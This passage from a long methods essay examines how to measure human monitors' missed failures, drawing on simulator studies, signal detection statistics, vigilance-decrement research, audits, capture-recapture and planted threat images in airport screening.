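Other experimenters give a few skilled people many failures each and accept that the failures will no longer be a surprise. Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, tested ten instrument-rated pilots in a large NASA simulator that moves to reproduce the sensations of flight. Each pilot flew 32 simulated moon landings as a test, half with automatic control and half by hand. For five pilots, 8 of the 32 landings contained a failure, and for the other five, 24 did. The pilots had to detect each failure and say whether it was in a thruster or in the radar. All ten had trained with failures in half of the landings, so that training wouldn't give the two groups different expectations.

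Pilots who met more failures were better at telling them from normal flight. Their sensitivity (d′) was higher (p = 0.048), while the two groups' criteria did not differ significantly (p = 0.84). They correctly identified about 92% of failures, compared with roughly 80% in the other group, going by the averages for each type of control. (The text of the paper gives 87.5% for that group, which doesn't match its own breakdown.)

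This is the reverse of the usual pattern in visual search, where rarity mainly changes the criterion. The lunar result is weak evidence against that pattern. The effect on sensitivity is barely significant, and a comparison of two groups of five has 80% power only when they differ by about two standard deviations, so a sizeable shift in criterion could have gone undetected. A failure in every fourth landing also isn't rare, and nobody in the experiment could have been surprised that failures occurred.

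Marquez and Ramirez advise assessing trainees at both high and low failure frequencies, but they suggest using a single frequency, preferably a high one, for research on other influences. Using a single frequency is reasonable only if the other influences work the same way at every frequency. Their experiment found no significant interaction between failure frequency and level of automation (p = 0.47), but ten pilots are far too few to rule one out, and the NASA runway results suggest one is quite possible.

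### What 25 simulator studies add up to

Each experiment with a single failure yields little data, so it makes sense to combine them. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) searched the aviation literature for realistic simulator experiments with an unexpected event, such as a runway incursion, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light. They found 34 experiments, 25 of which reported misses in a form they could classify. They called the first or only unexpected event a "black swan" and any later one a "gray swan".

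They had also hoped to use accident reports, but in nearly all relevant accidents the pilots eventually noticed the problem. A miss in a simulator often means that the pilot hadn't noticed before the trial ended, while in an accident the pilot may notice just too late.

Averaged across conditions, pilots missed 32% of the events. First failures and later ones differed, but only for events outside the window:

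| Location of the event | First failures missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All | 48% | 29% |

The average of 32% is much closer to the rate for later events than to the rate for first failures. For an unwarned pilot, 48% is therefore a better starting estimate, or 50% for hazards outside the aircraft.

Wickens and colleagues calculated a miss rate for each category by dividing the total missed events by the total events across all its studies, then compared categories with chi-square tests. This gives larger studies more weight. They also considered using one miss rate per study, weighted equally, but very small studies would have added a lot of noise, and some comparisons had only one or two studies in a category.

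The analysis used a significance level of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05 because it was exploratory and the studies were few. At that level, one in ten comparisons with no real difference will look significant. This matters little for the gap between 50% and 23%, which has a chi-square statistic of 24.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at 0.05. The test treats all events as independent, although some pilots contributed several later events. Correcting for this would make the gap non-significant at 0.05 only if the design effect exceeded 6.

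More seriously, the first failures and the later events came largely from different studies, which used different displays. Many of the first failures outside the window occurred in flights with a *highway-in-the-sky*, a display that draws the route as a path for the pilot to follow and tends to keep the pilot looking inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of first failures outside the window with this display and 33% without it. For the overall rate to be 50%, about three quarters of these failures must have occurred in flights with the display.

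The effect of surprise could therefore be much smaller than the table suggests. If 33% is the right figure for first failures with ordinary instruments, the gap from later events is 10 percentage points rather than 27. This comparison is also rough because some later events may have come from flights with the highway display. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this confound and suspect that similar differences between studies hid an effect of surprise inside the cockpit.

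Adding up counts across studies can also create a difference that no single study contains. Suppose one experiment uses a hazard that is hard to see, and pilots miss 60% of its 60 first failures and 60% of its 20 later events. Another uses one that is easy to see, and pilots miss 20% of its 20 first failures and 20% of its 60 later events. Surprise makes no difference in either experiment. But in the combined counts, pilots missed 40 of 80 first failures (50%) and 24 of 80 later events (30%), and a chi-square test gives p = 0.01. Calculating the difference within each study and then averaging the differences avoids this problem, but it works only for studies that include both kinds of event, and many of the 25 included only one.

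Other parts of the analysis also rest on little data. The five classifications (phase of flight, type of display and so on) divide the events into 64 possible combinations, several of which had no usable data. Pilots missed 50% of events during departure, the highest rate for any phase of flight, but that rate comes from one study with eight pilots. If each pilot met one event, four of the eight missed it, and the interval is 22% to 78%. The kind of event may explain the lower rate during taxiing (20%) just as well as the phase of flight does.

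Wickens and colleagues wanted clear targets for testing a computer model of pilots' attention, so they chose the contrasts they report partly for their statistical strength. Selecting strong effects tends to exaggerate their size. The meta-analysis is good evidence that pilots in simulators often miss unexpected events, perhaps a third to a half of them the first time, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many of those misses are due to surprise.

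### One event from many people or many events from a few

The ten lunar-lander pilots faced 160 failures in total. If two outcomes from the same pilot have a correlation of 0.2, testing 38 people with one failure each would provide about as much information.

The two experiments would measure different things, though. Suppose that monitors miss 48% of first failures and 29% of later ones, as the meta-analysis suggests at face value. An experiment with repeated failures will give a miss rate of about 29%, which is 19 points too low for first failures, however many events it includes. An experiment with one failure per person avoids this bias but still has random error. The standard error is about 9 points with 30 people, and 19 points, the same size as the bias, with seven. If surprise raises the miss rate by only 10 points, from 23% to 33%, the standard error equals the bias with about 22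 people. A small group of surprised people therefore usually gives a better estimate of how many people miss a first failure than many events from people who are on the alert.

Comparing two displays by first failures is much more expensive. Detecting a drop from 30% to 15% requires 121 independent events per display, and therefore 242 people. Kennedy and colleagues paid their participants $50 each. At that rate, paying 242 members of the public would cost about $12,000, not counting simulator time. Finding 242 volunteers may be impossible if they must be airline pilots or reactor operators, and early participants may warn their colleagues about the surprise.

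Experiments with repeated failures are better when monitors on the job meet failures often enough to expect them, as the reviewer with 10 wrong decisions a month presumably does. They are also necessary for judging an individual, because catching or missing a single failure is almost no evidence of whether someone is a good monitor. A comparison of displays can still be valid when repetition makes failures somewhat less surprising, provided that surprise affects detection about equally with both displays. The NASA experiment gives reason to doubt that it does when one condition leaves people with much more spare attention than the other.

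An experimenter can give each person several failures in random order and analyse the first one separately. With 120 people and four kinds of failure, about 30 people would meet each kind first. The first failures give an estimate of how often unwarned people miss a failure, and the later ones show how quickly people become alert. Because every kind appears in every position, better detection of an easy failure won't be mistaken for an effect of experience, as may have happened with the plane in the NASA study. Thirty first failures of each kind are enough to detect only large differences between kinds. The experimenter also has to decide before collecting the data that the first failures are the main result. Otherwise the later ones, which are three times as numerous and probably easier to catch, will dominate the average.

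## Separating sensitivity from willingness to report

A miss rate shows what share of failures get through, but not why. Suppose a reviewer who used to catch 90% of wrong decisions now catches 60%. Either he has become worse at telling wrong decisions from sound ones (lower sensitivity) or he now needs more evidence before flagging a decision (a stricter criterion).

The two causes need different remedies. Suppose he used to flag 1 sound decision in 1,000. If only his criterion has changed, his employer can ask him to flag more readily, and he will catch 90% again with about 10 false alarms in 10,000 decisions, as before. If he has lost sensitivity, flagging more readily until he catches 90% could produce about 1,500 false alarms in the same number of decisions, by the formulas below. In that case, a clearer display or more time per decision would probably help him more.

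Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, and the remedies employers adopted for it would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. Disagreements between radiologists about the same X-ray puzzled the profession until researchers found that the radiologists were using different criteria. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

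### The formulas

If *H* is the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2.

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. The criterion, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the average sound case and the average wrong one. It is positive if the monitor leans towards passing cases and negative if the monitor leans towards flagging them. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, someone detects 93.3% of signals and raises false alarms on 30.9% of the other trials. The two z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and *c* is −0.5.

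These formulas assume that the evidence from sound decisions and the evidence from wrong ones follow bell curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes whenever the criterion does. Suppose the evidence from wrong decisions is 25% more spread out than the evidence from sound ones, and the reviewer's detection rate drops from 90% to 60% only because his criterion became stricter. His calculated d′ would rise from 4.4 to 4.6, as if he had become better at telling wrong decisions from sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and yes-or-no answers aren't enough to test it.

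### What happens with no false alarms

The reviewer in the running example caught 7 of 10 wrong decisions and raised no false alarms. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the formula gives no usable d′ for him.

The log-linear correction gets around this by adding 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of events and to the number of sound decisions. His detection rate becomes 7.5/11 and his false alarm rate 0.5/9,991, so d′ is 0.47 + 3.89, or about 4.4. If he had checked only 90 sound decisions, the corrected false alarm rate would be 0.5/91 and d′ would be 0.47 + 2.54, or about 3.0. His criterion would also fall, from 1.7 to 1.0. Both changes come entirely from the number of sound decisions he checked, because he responded to the 10 events in the same way and raised no false alarms in either case.

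This can make comparisons between event frequencies misleading. A typical laboratory study has ten events among 100 cases, while the reviewer sees ten among 10,000. An experimenter who compared the corrected figures would conclude that the reviewer becomes much more sensitive when errors are rare, even though the difference arises only because he passed more sound decisions.

Other corrections have the same problem. A common alternative changes only extreme rates, replacing a rate of zero with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two in simulated experiments of 20 to 400 trials. The average d′ from the log-linear correction was always too low, while the average from the alternative could be too low or too high and was usually further off. With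 a true d′ of 3, a false alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear correction gave an average of 2.98 and the alternative gave 3.12. Both were less accurate when the criterion was far from neutral, as it is for someone who almost never flags anything. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, recommend adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count. Adding 0.25 instead of 0.5 raises the reviewer's d′ from 4.4 to 4.6.

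It is more honest to report a lower bound on d′ than a corrected estimate. If the reviewer raises no false alarms in 9,990 sound decisions, his false alarm rate is probably below 0.03%. Assuming his true detection rate is 70%, his d′ is then at least about 4.0. With no false alarms in 90 sound decisions, it is at least about 2.4. These two bounds are consistent with each other, whereas the corrected estimates of 4.4 and 3.0 appear to conflict.

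Some researchers use A′, a measure of sensitivity that is supposed to avoid assumptions about bell curves. With no false alarms, its formula reduces to 0.75 + *H*/4, which is the detection rate, *H*, on another scale. Any drop in detection then lowers A′, whether people have become less sensitive to failures or less willing to report them.

### How a stricter criterion passes for lost sensitivity

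Several causes could explain the reviewer's drop from 90% to 60%. The table includes one that the two formulas leave out, a *lapse*, in which the monitor stops attending altogether and lets everything through.

| What happened | Detection rate | False alarms per 100,000 sound cases | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 90% | 100 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
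| Lower sensitivity, same *c* | 60% | 1,960 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Lapses a third of the time | 60% | 67 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

False alarms can distinguish these explanations only if there are enough sound cases. Suppose a tester has 1,000 sound cases and 100 events from before the drop, and the same numbers from after it. If the reviewer's criterion became stricter but their sensitivity stayed the same, the tester should expect one false alarm before the drop and 0.02 after it. There is a 37% chance that she sees none before the drop. If she also sees none after it, the log-linear correction gives the same false alarm rate for both periods, and d′ appears to fall from about 4.5 to 3.5. If she sees one before and none after, d′ still appears to fall by 0.7.

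She would need about 8,500 sound cases from each period to have an 80% chance of showing that false alarms became rarer. At a minute per case, she would spend three and a half weeks reviewing full-time before the drop and another three and a half weeks after it. When the decline happens within a two-hour watch, researchers can get enough cases only by pooling many people.

A sharp rise in false alarms would be easier to see, since the third row implies about 20 in 1,000 sound cases, but lost sensitivity doesn't always cause one. If wrong decisions start to look less suspicious while sound ones look no different, a reviewer who keeps the same standard will catch fewer errors but raise just as many false alarms. A steady, low false alarm rate therefore doesn't show whether sensitivity or willingness to report has fallen.

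Klein and Feltmate describe simulations from 2021 in which McCarley and colleagues tested how measures of sensitivity behave near this floor. A′ fell spuriously whenever the criterion moved away from neutral. A log-linear measure held up well, which seems to contradict the arithmetic above. The scale may explain this. Their measure was the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong case looks worse than a randomly chosen sound one. On that scale, the false drop in d′ from 4.5 to 3.5 is a change from 0.999 to 0.994, which is as hard to notice as a real drop of the same size.

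### The dispute over the vigilance decrement

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection as people spend longer on watch, which Mackworth found in the 1940s. Psychologists have argued for more than 60 years about whether people lose sensitivity or become less willing to report a signal. Klein and Feltmate trace the disagreement to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change over a watch to a stricter criterion for reporting, and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). By 1970 Swets and Kristofferson could list more than ten studies that had found no fall in d′. They advised researchers to use weaker signals, with a d′ between 1 and 2, and to aim for false alarm rates above 2%.

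Many researchers didn't follow that advice, and opinion shifted in the opposite direction. In 1979 Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls only when cases come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 conditions from 42 studies found that sensitivity also fell in many other kinds of task.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this in 2016. They argued that false alarms in modern vigilance tasks are so rare that a stricter criterion can't reduce them further, so the formulas yield a lower sensitivity instead. In their 12-minute experiment, people watched a stream of words and responded to names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named common objects. For the second group, some of the other words were lures that named creatures without four legs, and these were as frequent as targets.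 When the researchers analysed all the words together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become stricter. When they compared only targets with lures, where false alarms were common enough to fall, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not decline.

In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied that a shortage of false alarms distorts the measured criterion as well as d′, so it can't justify accepting one and rejecting the other. The lures also create three kinds of word instead of two, so there are two possible criteria, one between objects and lures and one between lures and targets. They also objected that people did the task online, without supervision, and that Thomson and colleagues had passed over earlier research on expectations, mental workload and individual differences. They considered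 the 1995 meta-analysis, which Thomson and colleagues had cited, strong evidence that sensitivity falls in some tasks.

The objection about the measured criterion is correct, but it justifies suspending judgement, not keeping the older view. The meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either, because pooling studies doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. The objection about three kinds of word is weaker, because participants had only one response to make and so needed only one criterion. The objection about online testing became weaker in 2019, when two of the critics ran the word task in a laboratory with 130 people. Hancock and Szalma (2019), in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, call the result a partial replication, and it matched the original when they used nonparametric and corrected measures.

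Gyles, Yamani and McCarley later raised a better objection to the word task in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They point out that signal detection theory assumes the evidence is uncertain, and in some tasks it isn't. Someone who reads the word "eagle" knows that eagles don't have four legs. If he responds anyway, he has probably slipped or guessed, and d′ is the wrong description of that error. The same is true when a reviewer approves a decision he would have recognised as wrong if he had read it.

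### Using signals of graded strength

Lapses and guesses leave an experimenter with too many unknowns. A yes-or-no test produces two numbers, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and no analysis can extract four quantities from two. McCarley and his colleagues therefore vary the strength of the signal from trial to trial and plot how often people report each strength, which gives an S-shaped *psychometric curve*:

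share reported at strength *x* = (1 − *λ*) × Φ((*x* − *k*)/*σ*) + *λ* × *g*.

Φ is the inverse of z and turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. The cutoff *k* is how strong a person's impression must be before they report, and *σ* is the noise in that impression, so a larger *σ* means lower sensitivity. The lapse rate *λ* is the share of trials on which the person isn't paying attention, and *g* is how often they guess "yes" on those trials.

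Each of these changes the curve differently. The figures below start from a cutoff of 2 and noise of 1, with no lapses.

| Signal strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Cutoff rises to 2.5 | 1% | 7% | 31% | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Noise rises to 1.5 | 9% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| Lapses on 10% of trials, never guessing "yes" | 2% | 14% | 45% | 76% | 88% | 90% |

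An experimenter who used only signals of strength 4 would see detection drop from 98% to about 90% whether the cause was a higher cutoff, noise, or lapses. Testing the full range of strengths lets her tell these causes apart. A higher cutoff moves the curve of detection rate against signal strength to the right, noise makes it less steep, and lapses lower its ceiling, so that people miss even unmistakable signals. Middling strengths provide most of the information, because people report them often enough for the rate to rise or fall.

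The first study to use this method, McCarley and Yamani's *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults. By the last block, the criterion had become stricter, sensitivity had dropped and lapses had increased. Later studies found weaker evidence of lost sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues fitted curves to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. Their commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reports clear changes in criterion and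 lapses but none in sensitivity. They suggest that sensitivity dropped in the first study because participants had to remember what a standard stimulus looked like, and this memory faded even though their eyesight stayed the same.

*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a later preprint, describes the hardest test so far. Its 356 participants saw pairs of small marks in moving visual noise, 40 pairs a minute, and reported the pairs that were unusually far apart. The experimenters chose the noise and the pace to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. Participants did adopt a stricter criterion, lapse more often and guess "yes" less often. The experimenters also reanalysed an earlier study, presumably the one with 99 people, and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a misspecified model. If guessing changes during the watch and the model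 doesn't account for this properly, the fitted curve may become less steep, which looks like lost sensitivity.

Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed a task to address this problem. People watch a stream of images, 90% of which appear for 800 milliseconds and 10% for 1,120, and report the longer ones. Detection declines within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decline several times in one session and collect more data. False alarms were still too rare in existing versions, and using instructions or rewards to increase them was untested.

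Their group has since changed the task so that people judge every image as short or long. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, found that detections and false alarms both fell over time. The criterion rose by 0.068 (interval 0.037 to 0.098) per unit of time, presumably a block of about five minutes, while d′ changed by −0.022 (interval −0.061 to 0.016). These results are good evidence for a stricter criterion, but they don't rule out a loss of sensitivity. If d′ kept falling at the rate at the lower end of its interval, it would drop by about 0.7 in an hour.

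A stricter criterion and more frequent lapses probably explain most of the decline in tasks like these. Sensitivity may also fall in some of them, perhaps where people must remember a standard, but the loss seems small. This fits Mackworth's old observation, which Klein and Feltmate recall, that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

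### What the extra data cost in realism

Psychometric curves need many signals, and these experiments present them far more often than almost anyone monitoring automation would encounter them. In Gyles and colleagues' task, people saw four three-digit readings at a time and judged whether they came from a normal or an abnormal source. The abnormal source supplied 20% of the trials, and each trial lasted 1.5 seconds, so four minutes contained about 32 critical events. The reviewer would need about three months to encounter that many. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues compared target frequencies of 10%, 15% and 20% in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, and even the lowest is 100 times the reviewer's.

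Since rarity makes people stricter, a criterion shift measured at 20% is unlikely to be the same size at 0.1%. The lapse rate may not carry over either. Someone who has approved 900 sound decisions in a row has much more opportunity to stop paying attention for long than someone who has to respond every second and a half. The change in task matters too. Gyles and colleagues found that, over time in the number task, people lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often, but their judgements also became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, and overall performance barely declined.

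Graded signals also have to be weaker than many real failures, because a signal that everyone recognises can't be used to measure the criterion. If real failures are obvious once the monitor looks at them, the most relevant part of the curve is its ceiling, which shows how often people miss unmistakable signals.

A tester who needs to keep failures rare can instead use lures like those of Thomson and colleagues. Here, the lures would be sound decisions that look wrong, such as the correct refusal of a loan to an applicant with a high income. They raise the false alarm rate without adding any failures. Suppose the reviewer flags 10% of the lures at first. The criterion shift that lowers detection from 90% to 60% would lower that to about 1%. Roughly 100 lures from each period would give an 80% chance of showing the difference, compared with 8,500 ordinary sound decisions.

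Look-alikes can themselves change how a reviewer behaves. A reviewer who learns that suspicious cases usually turn out to be sound may become stricter about what to flag, so look-alikes should be no more common in the test than they are at work. A reviewer could also flag fewer of them because of lapses in attention. The tester can check for lapses by including a few unmistakable errors, which a strict reviewer will still catch and an inattentive one will miss. But each of these errors is a critical event, so she can add only a handful before failures stop being rare.

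## Measuring misses in real operation: audits, second reviewers and planted events

Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of the failures that occurred, so an employer can't count the ones a reviewer missed. To estimate the miss rate, the employer can recheck some of the decisions the reviewer passed, have a second person review the same cases, or plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

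### Why incident reports can't supply a miss rate

A missed failure enters the record only if it does visible harm and someone traces the harm back to it. An applicant wrongly refused a loan may go to another bank. A passenger who carries a forgotten knife through a checkpoint usually takes it home, and the airport never finds out.

Suppose one missed error in ten leads to a complaint. A reviewer catches 70 errors and misses 30, and 3 of those misses lead to complaints. A manager who compares catches with complaints will conclude that the reviewer missed 3 errors out of 73, or 4%, when the reviewer actually missed 30%. To correct the figure, the manager would need to know what share of misses leads to complaints, and he can't work that out without a count of all the misses.

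Trends in complaints are just as hard to interpret. If complaints double, the software may be making more errors, the reviewer may be missing more of them, or more customers may have learned where to complain.

### Rechecking the cases that passed

The most direct remedy is an audit, in which someone rechecks a random sample of the passed decisions. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 of the 9,993, each of the 3 missed errors has about one chance in ten of being in the sample. The probability that the sample contains none of them is

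(8,993/9,993) × (8,992/9,992) × (8,991/9,991) = 0.73.

So about 73% of such audits would take about 17 hours and find nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, the auditor would have to recheck about 6,300 decisions.

A clean audit only loosely limits how many errors the reviewer could have missed. If he had missed 28, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Given his 7 catches, a clean audit is therefore compatible with any detection rate from 20% to 100%. If the auditor finds no errors, the estimated detection rate is 100%. If the auditor finds one, the natural estimate is that there are 10 among the passed decisions, which gives a detection rate of 7 in 17, or 41%. The estimated number of missed errors is right on average over many audits, but luck makes any single audit of this size far off.

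Auditors can do better by sampling risky cases more heavily. Suppose the software reports how confident it was in each decision, and the 1,000 passed decisions with the lowest confidence contain 2 of the 3 missed errors. The auditor still rechecks 1,000 decisions in total but takes more of them from the low-confidence group:

| Low-confidence decisions rechecked | Other decisions rechecked | Chance of finding none of the 3 errors | Missed errors a clean sample can't rule out among the others |
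|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 73% | 28 |
| 500 | 500 | 24% | 52 |
| 800 | 200 | 4% | 132 |

The auditor then has to weight each error by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the audit samples 800 of the low-confidence decisions and 200 of the other 8,993, an error from the low-confidence group counts as 1.25 errors and one from the rest counts as 45. An auditor who found only the two low-confidence errors would estimate 2.5 missed errors, close to the true 3. Without the weights, an audit aimed at risky cases would make the reviewer's work as a whole look worse than it is.

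As the last column of the table shows, concentrating on risky cases tells the auditor almost nothing about the rest, so the method depends on how good the risk score is. The score will overlook errors that the software made with full confidence, and a reviewer who sees the same score is probably more likely to let them through. An even split seems a sensible compromise when nobody has checked the score.

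The auditor can miss errors too. A random sample of 1,000 passed decisions contains 0.3 errors on average, so the auditor sees errors even more rarely than the reviewer did and is likely to miss some for the same reasons. Every error the auditor misses makes the reviewer look better. One remedy is to mix known errors into the audit pile, such as the 7 that the reviewer caught. This makes errors more frequent, which is fine because the audit isn't meant to measure how the auditor performs when errors are rare. Mixing in known errors also keeps the auditor from assuming that someone has already passed every decision in the pile.

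### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, putting it back and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. This is called *capture-recapture*, and it also works for errors if two people review the same cases independently. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. B's 10 errors serve as a sample of all the errors, and A caught 6 of them, so A's estimated detection rate is 60%. If A's 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are 20 errors:

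total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (12 × 10)/6 = 20.

Together, the two reviewers found 16 different errors, so by this estimate they both missed another 4. The estimate doesn't require knowing in advance which cases are wrong, but someone has to confirm that the flagged cases are errors.

The estimate is rough because A's detection rate is based on only 10 errors. The rate's Wilson interval is 31% to 83%, so the total could be anywhere from 16 to 38 errors. The method also takes a lot of time. At one error per 1,000 decisions, both reviewers would have to check about 20,000 decisions, which would take each of them eight weeks of full-time work.

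A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the errors B catches are no easier for A to catch than the ones B misses. Suppose there are 30 errors, including 10 that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because the screen doesn't show the relevant document. Of the other 20, A finds 12, B finds 10 and both find 6. The counts are the same as before, so the estimate is again 20 errors and a 60% detection rate for A, but A has actually caught 12 of 30, or 40%.

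Even a partial blind spot distorts the estimate. Suppose there are 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 20 errors, and they have about 16 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives about 24 errors and a detection rate of 82%, but the true figures are 40 errors and 50%. Shared blind spots always make the error count too low and the detection rate too high, because they increase the overlap. Letting B see A's flags has the same effect, since B will catch some errors only because A did.

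People who search the same images seem to share blind spots. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments by Wolfe's group in which one searcher tended to miss the targets that the other missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on whether a second searcher helps with rare targets as mixed, citing one study in which it did and one in which it didn't. In the mammogram study, however, at least one of the six later readers found each cancer that had been missed.

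Some workplaces already collect the data needed for capture-recapture. Chen and Howe describe how two radiologists at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia read every mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. An organisation that does this can compute the estimate with little extra work, provided it records both initial readings and confirms which flagged cases were cancers. It should treat the result as an upper limit on the detection rate. If a third person also reads everything, analysts can test whether two readers detect the same cases more often than chance would predict, but adding readers won't reveal errors that all of them miss.

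### Planted events

Planting errors avoids the search for unknown ones. Suppose the employer adds 100 wrong decisions to the reviewer's 10,000 and he misses 30 of them. The exact interval for his miss rate is 21% to 40%, compared with 7% to 65% from the 10 real errors. The extra reviewing takes him less than two hours, but someone has to invent the errors and make sure none takes effect if he approves it.

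With planted errors, the reviewer meets 110 errors in 10,100 decisions instead of 10 in 10,000, which raises the error frequency from 0.1% to 1.1%. People tend to miss fewer events when events are more common, so the narrow interval may not contain the figure the employer wanted, which is the reviewer's miss rate without planting. If he would miss 45% of errors in a month without planting, for example, an interval of 21% to 40% is too low. The planted errors may also differ from real ones. Airports have dealt with both problems for decades.

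### Threat image projection

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that airport screeners study the X-ray image of a bag for about six seconds before clearing or rejecting it. Real bombs are so rare that nobody could estimate a screener's miss rate from them. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows immediately whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

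The software typically plants images in 1% to 4% of bags. Under European Union rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a threshold must take more training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Because the scores have these consequences, they should distinguish good screeners from bad ones.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether it does, using four years of records from a European airport. The data covered 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. Their measure was *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people rather than chance. To estimate it, they split each screener's planted images into two random halves and checked how well the scores on one half matched those on the other. Reliability rises with the number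 of events according to a formula from 1910:

reliability with *k* times as many events = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability with the original number. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is better for decisions about someone's job, took 357. By the last half-year the figures had doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728 planted images in six months.

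Screeners became harder to tell apart because nearly all of them were doing well, and the average detection rate had risen to about 90%. Buser and colleagues can't say whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures, with four views of every item, and the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. An average screener saw more than 1,600 planted images over the period, so many of the items must have looked familiar.

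Reliable scores can still give the wrong miss rate, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read five kilos too low. To check for this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%. Planted images therefore help identify the better screeners but overstate how well screeners as a group find real objects. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

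One reason for the gap is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. Images that screeners had missed on the job made up a quarter of the sample but only about a tenth of all planted images, so the researchers reweighted the ratings to correct for this. About 24% of the images showed an artifact, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these faults. The faults were far more common when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%), so choosing bags more often would remove many of them.

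Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted images and missed 12%. If they caught every one of the 34% that looked unrealistic, they missed about 18% of the realistic ones. That is an extreme assumption, and the remaining images may still be easier to detect than a carefully hidden bomb. The raters could also report only the artifacts they noticed, and few of them had ever seen a real bomb on the screen.

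Threat image projection usually can't measure false alarms either. Screeners reject many bags for a bottle of water or a laptop left inside, and Buser and colleagues had only the total number of rejected bags, so they couldn't calculate sensitivity (d′) or the criterion. Some systems for checked baggage can count false alarms because they show complete prepared images, including harmless ones. This works only where screeners can't see the actual bag.

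### Covert tests and the 67 failures in 70

In June 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues) reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. According to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), government officials confirmed the result. The department classified the full results as secret, so the count still depends on unnamed officials.

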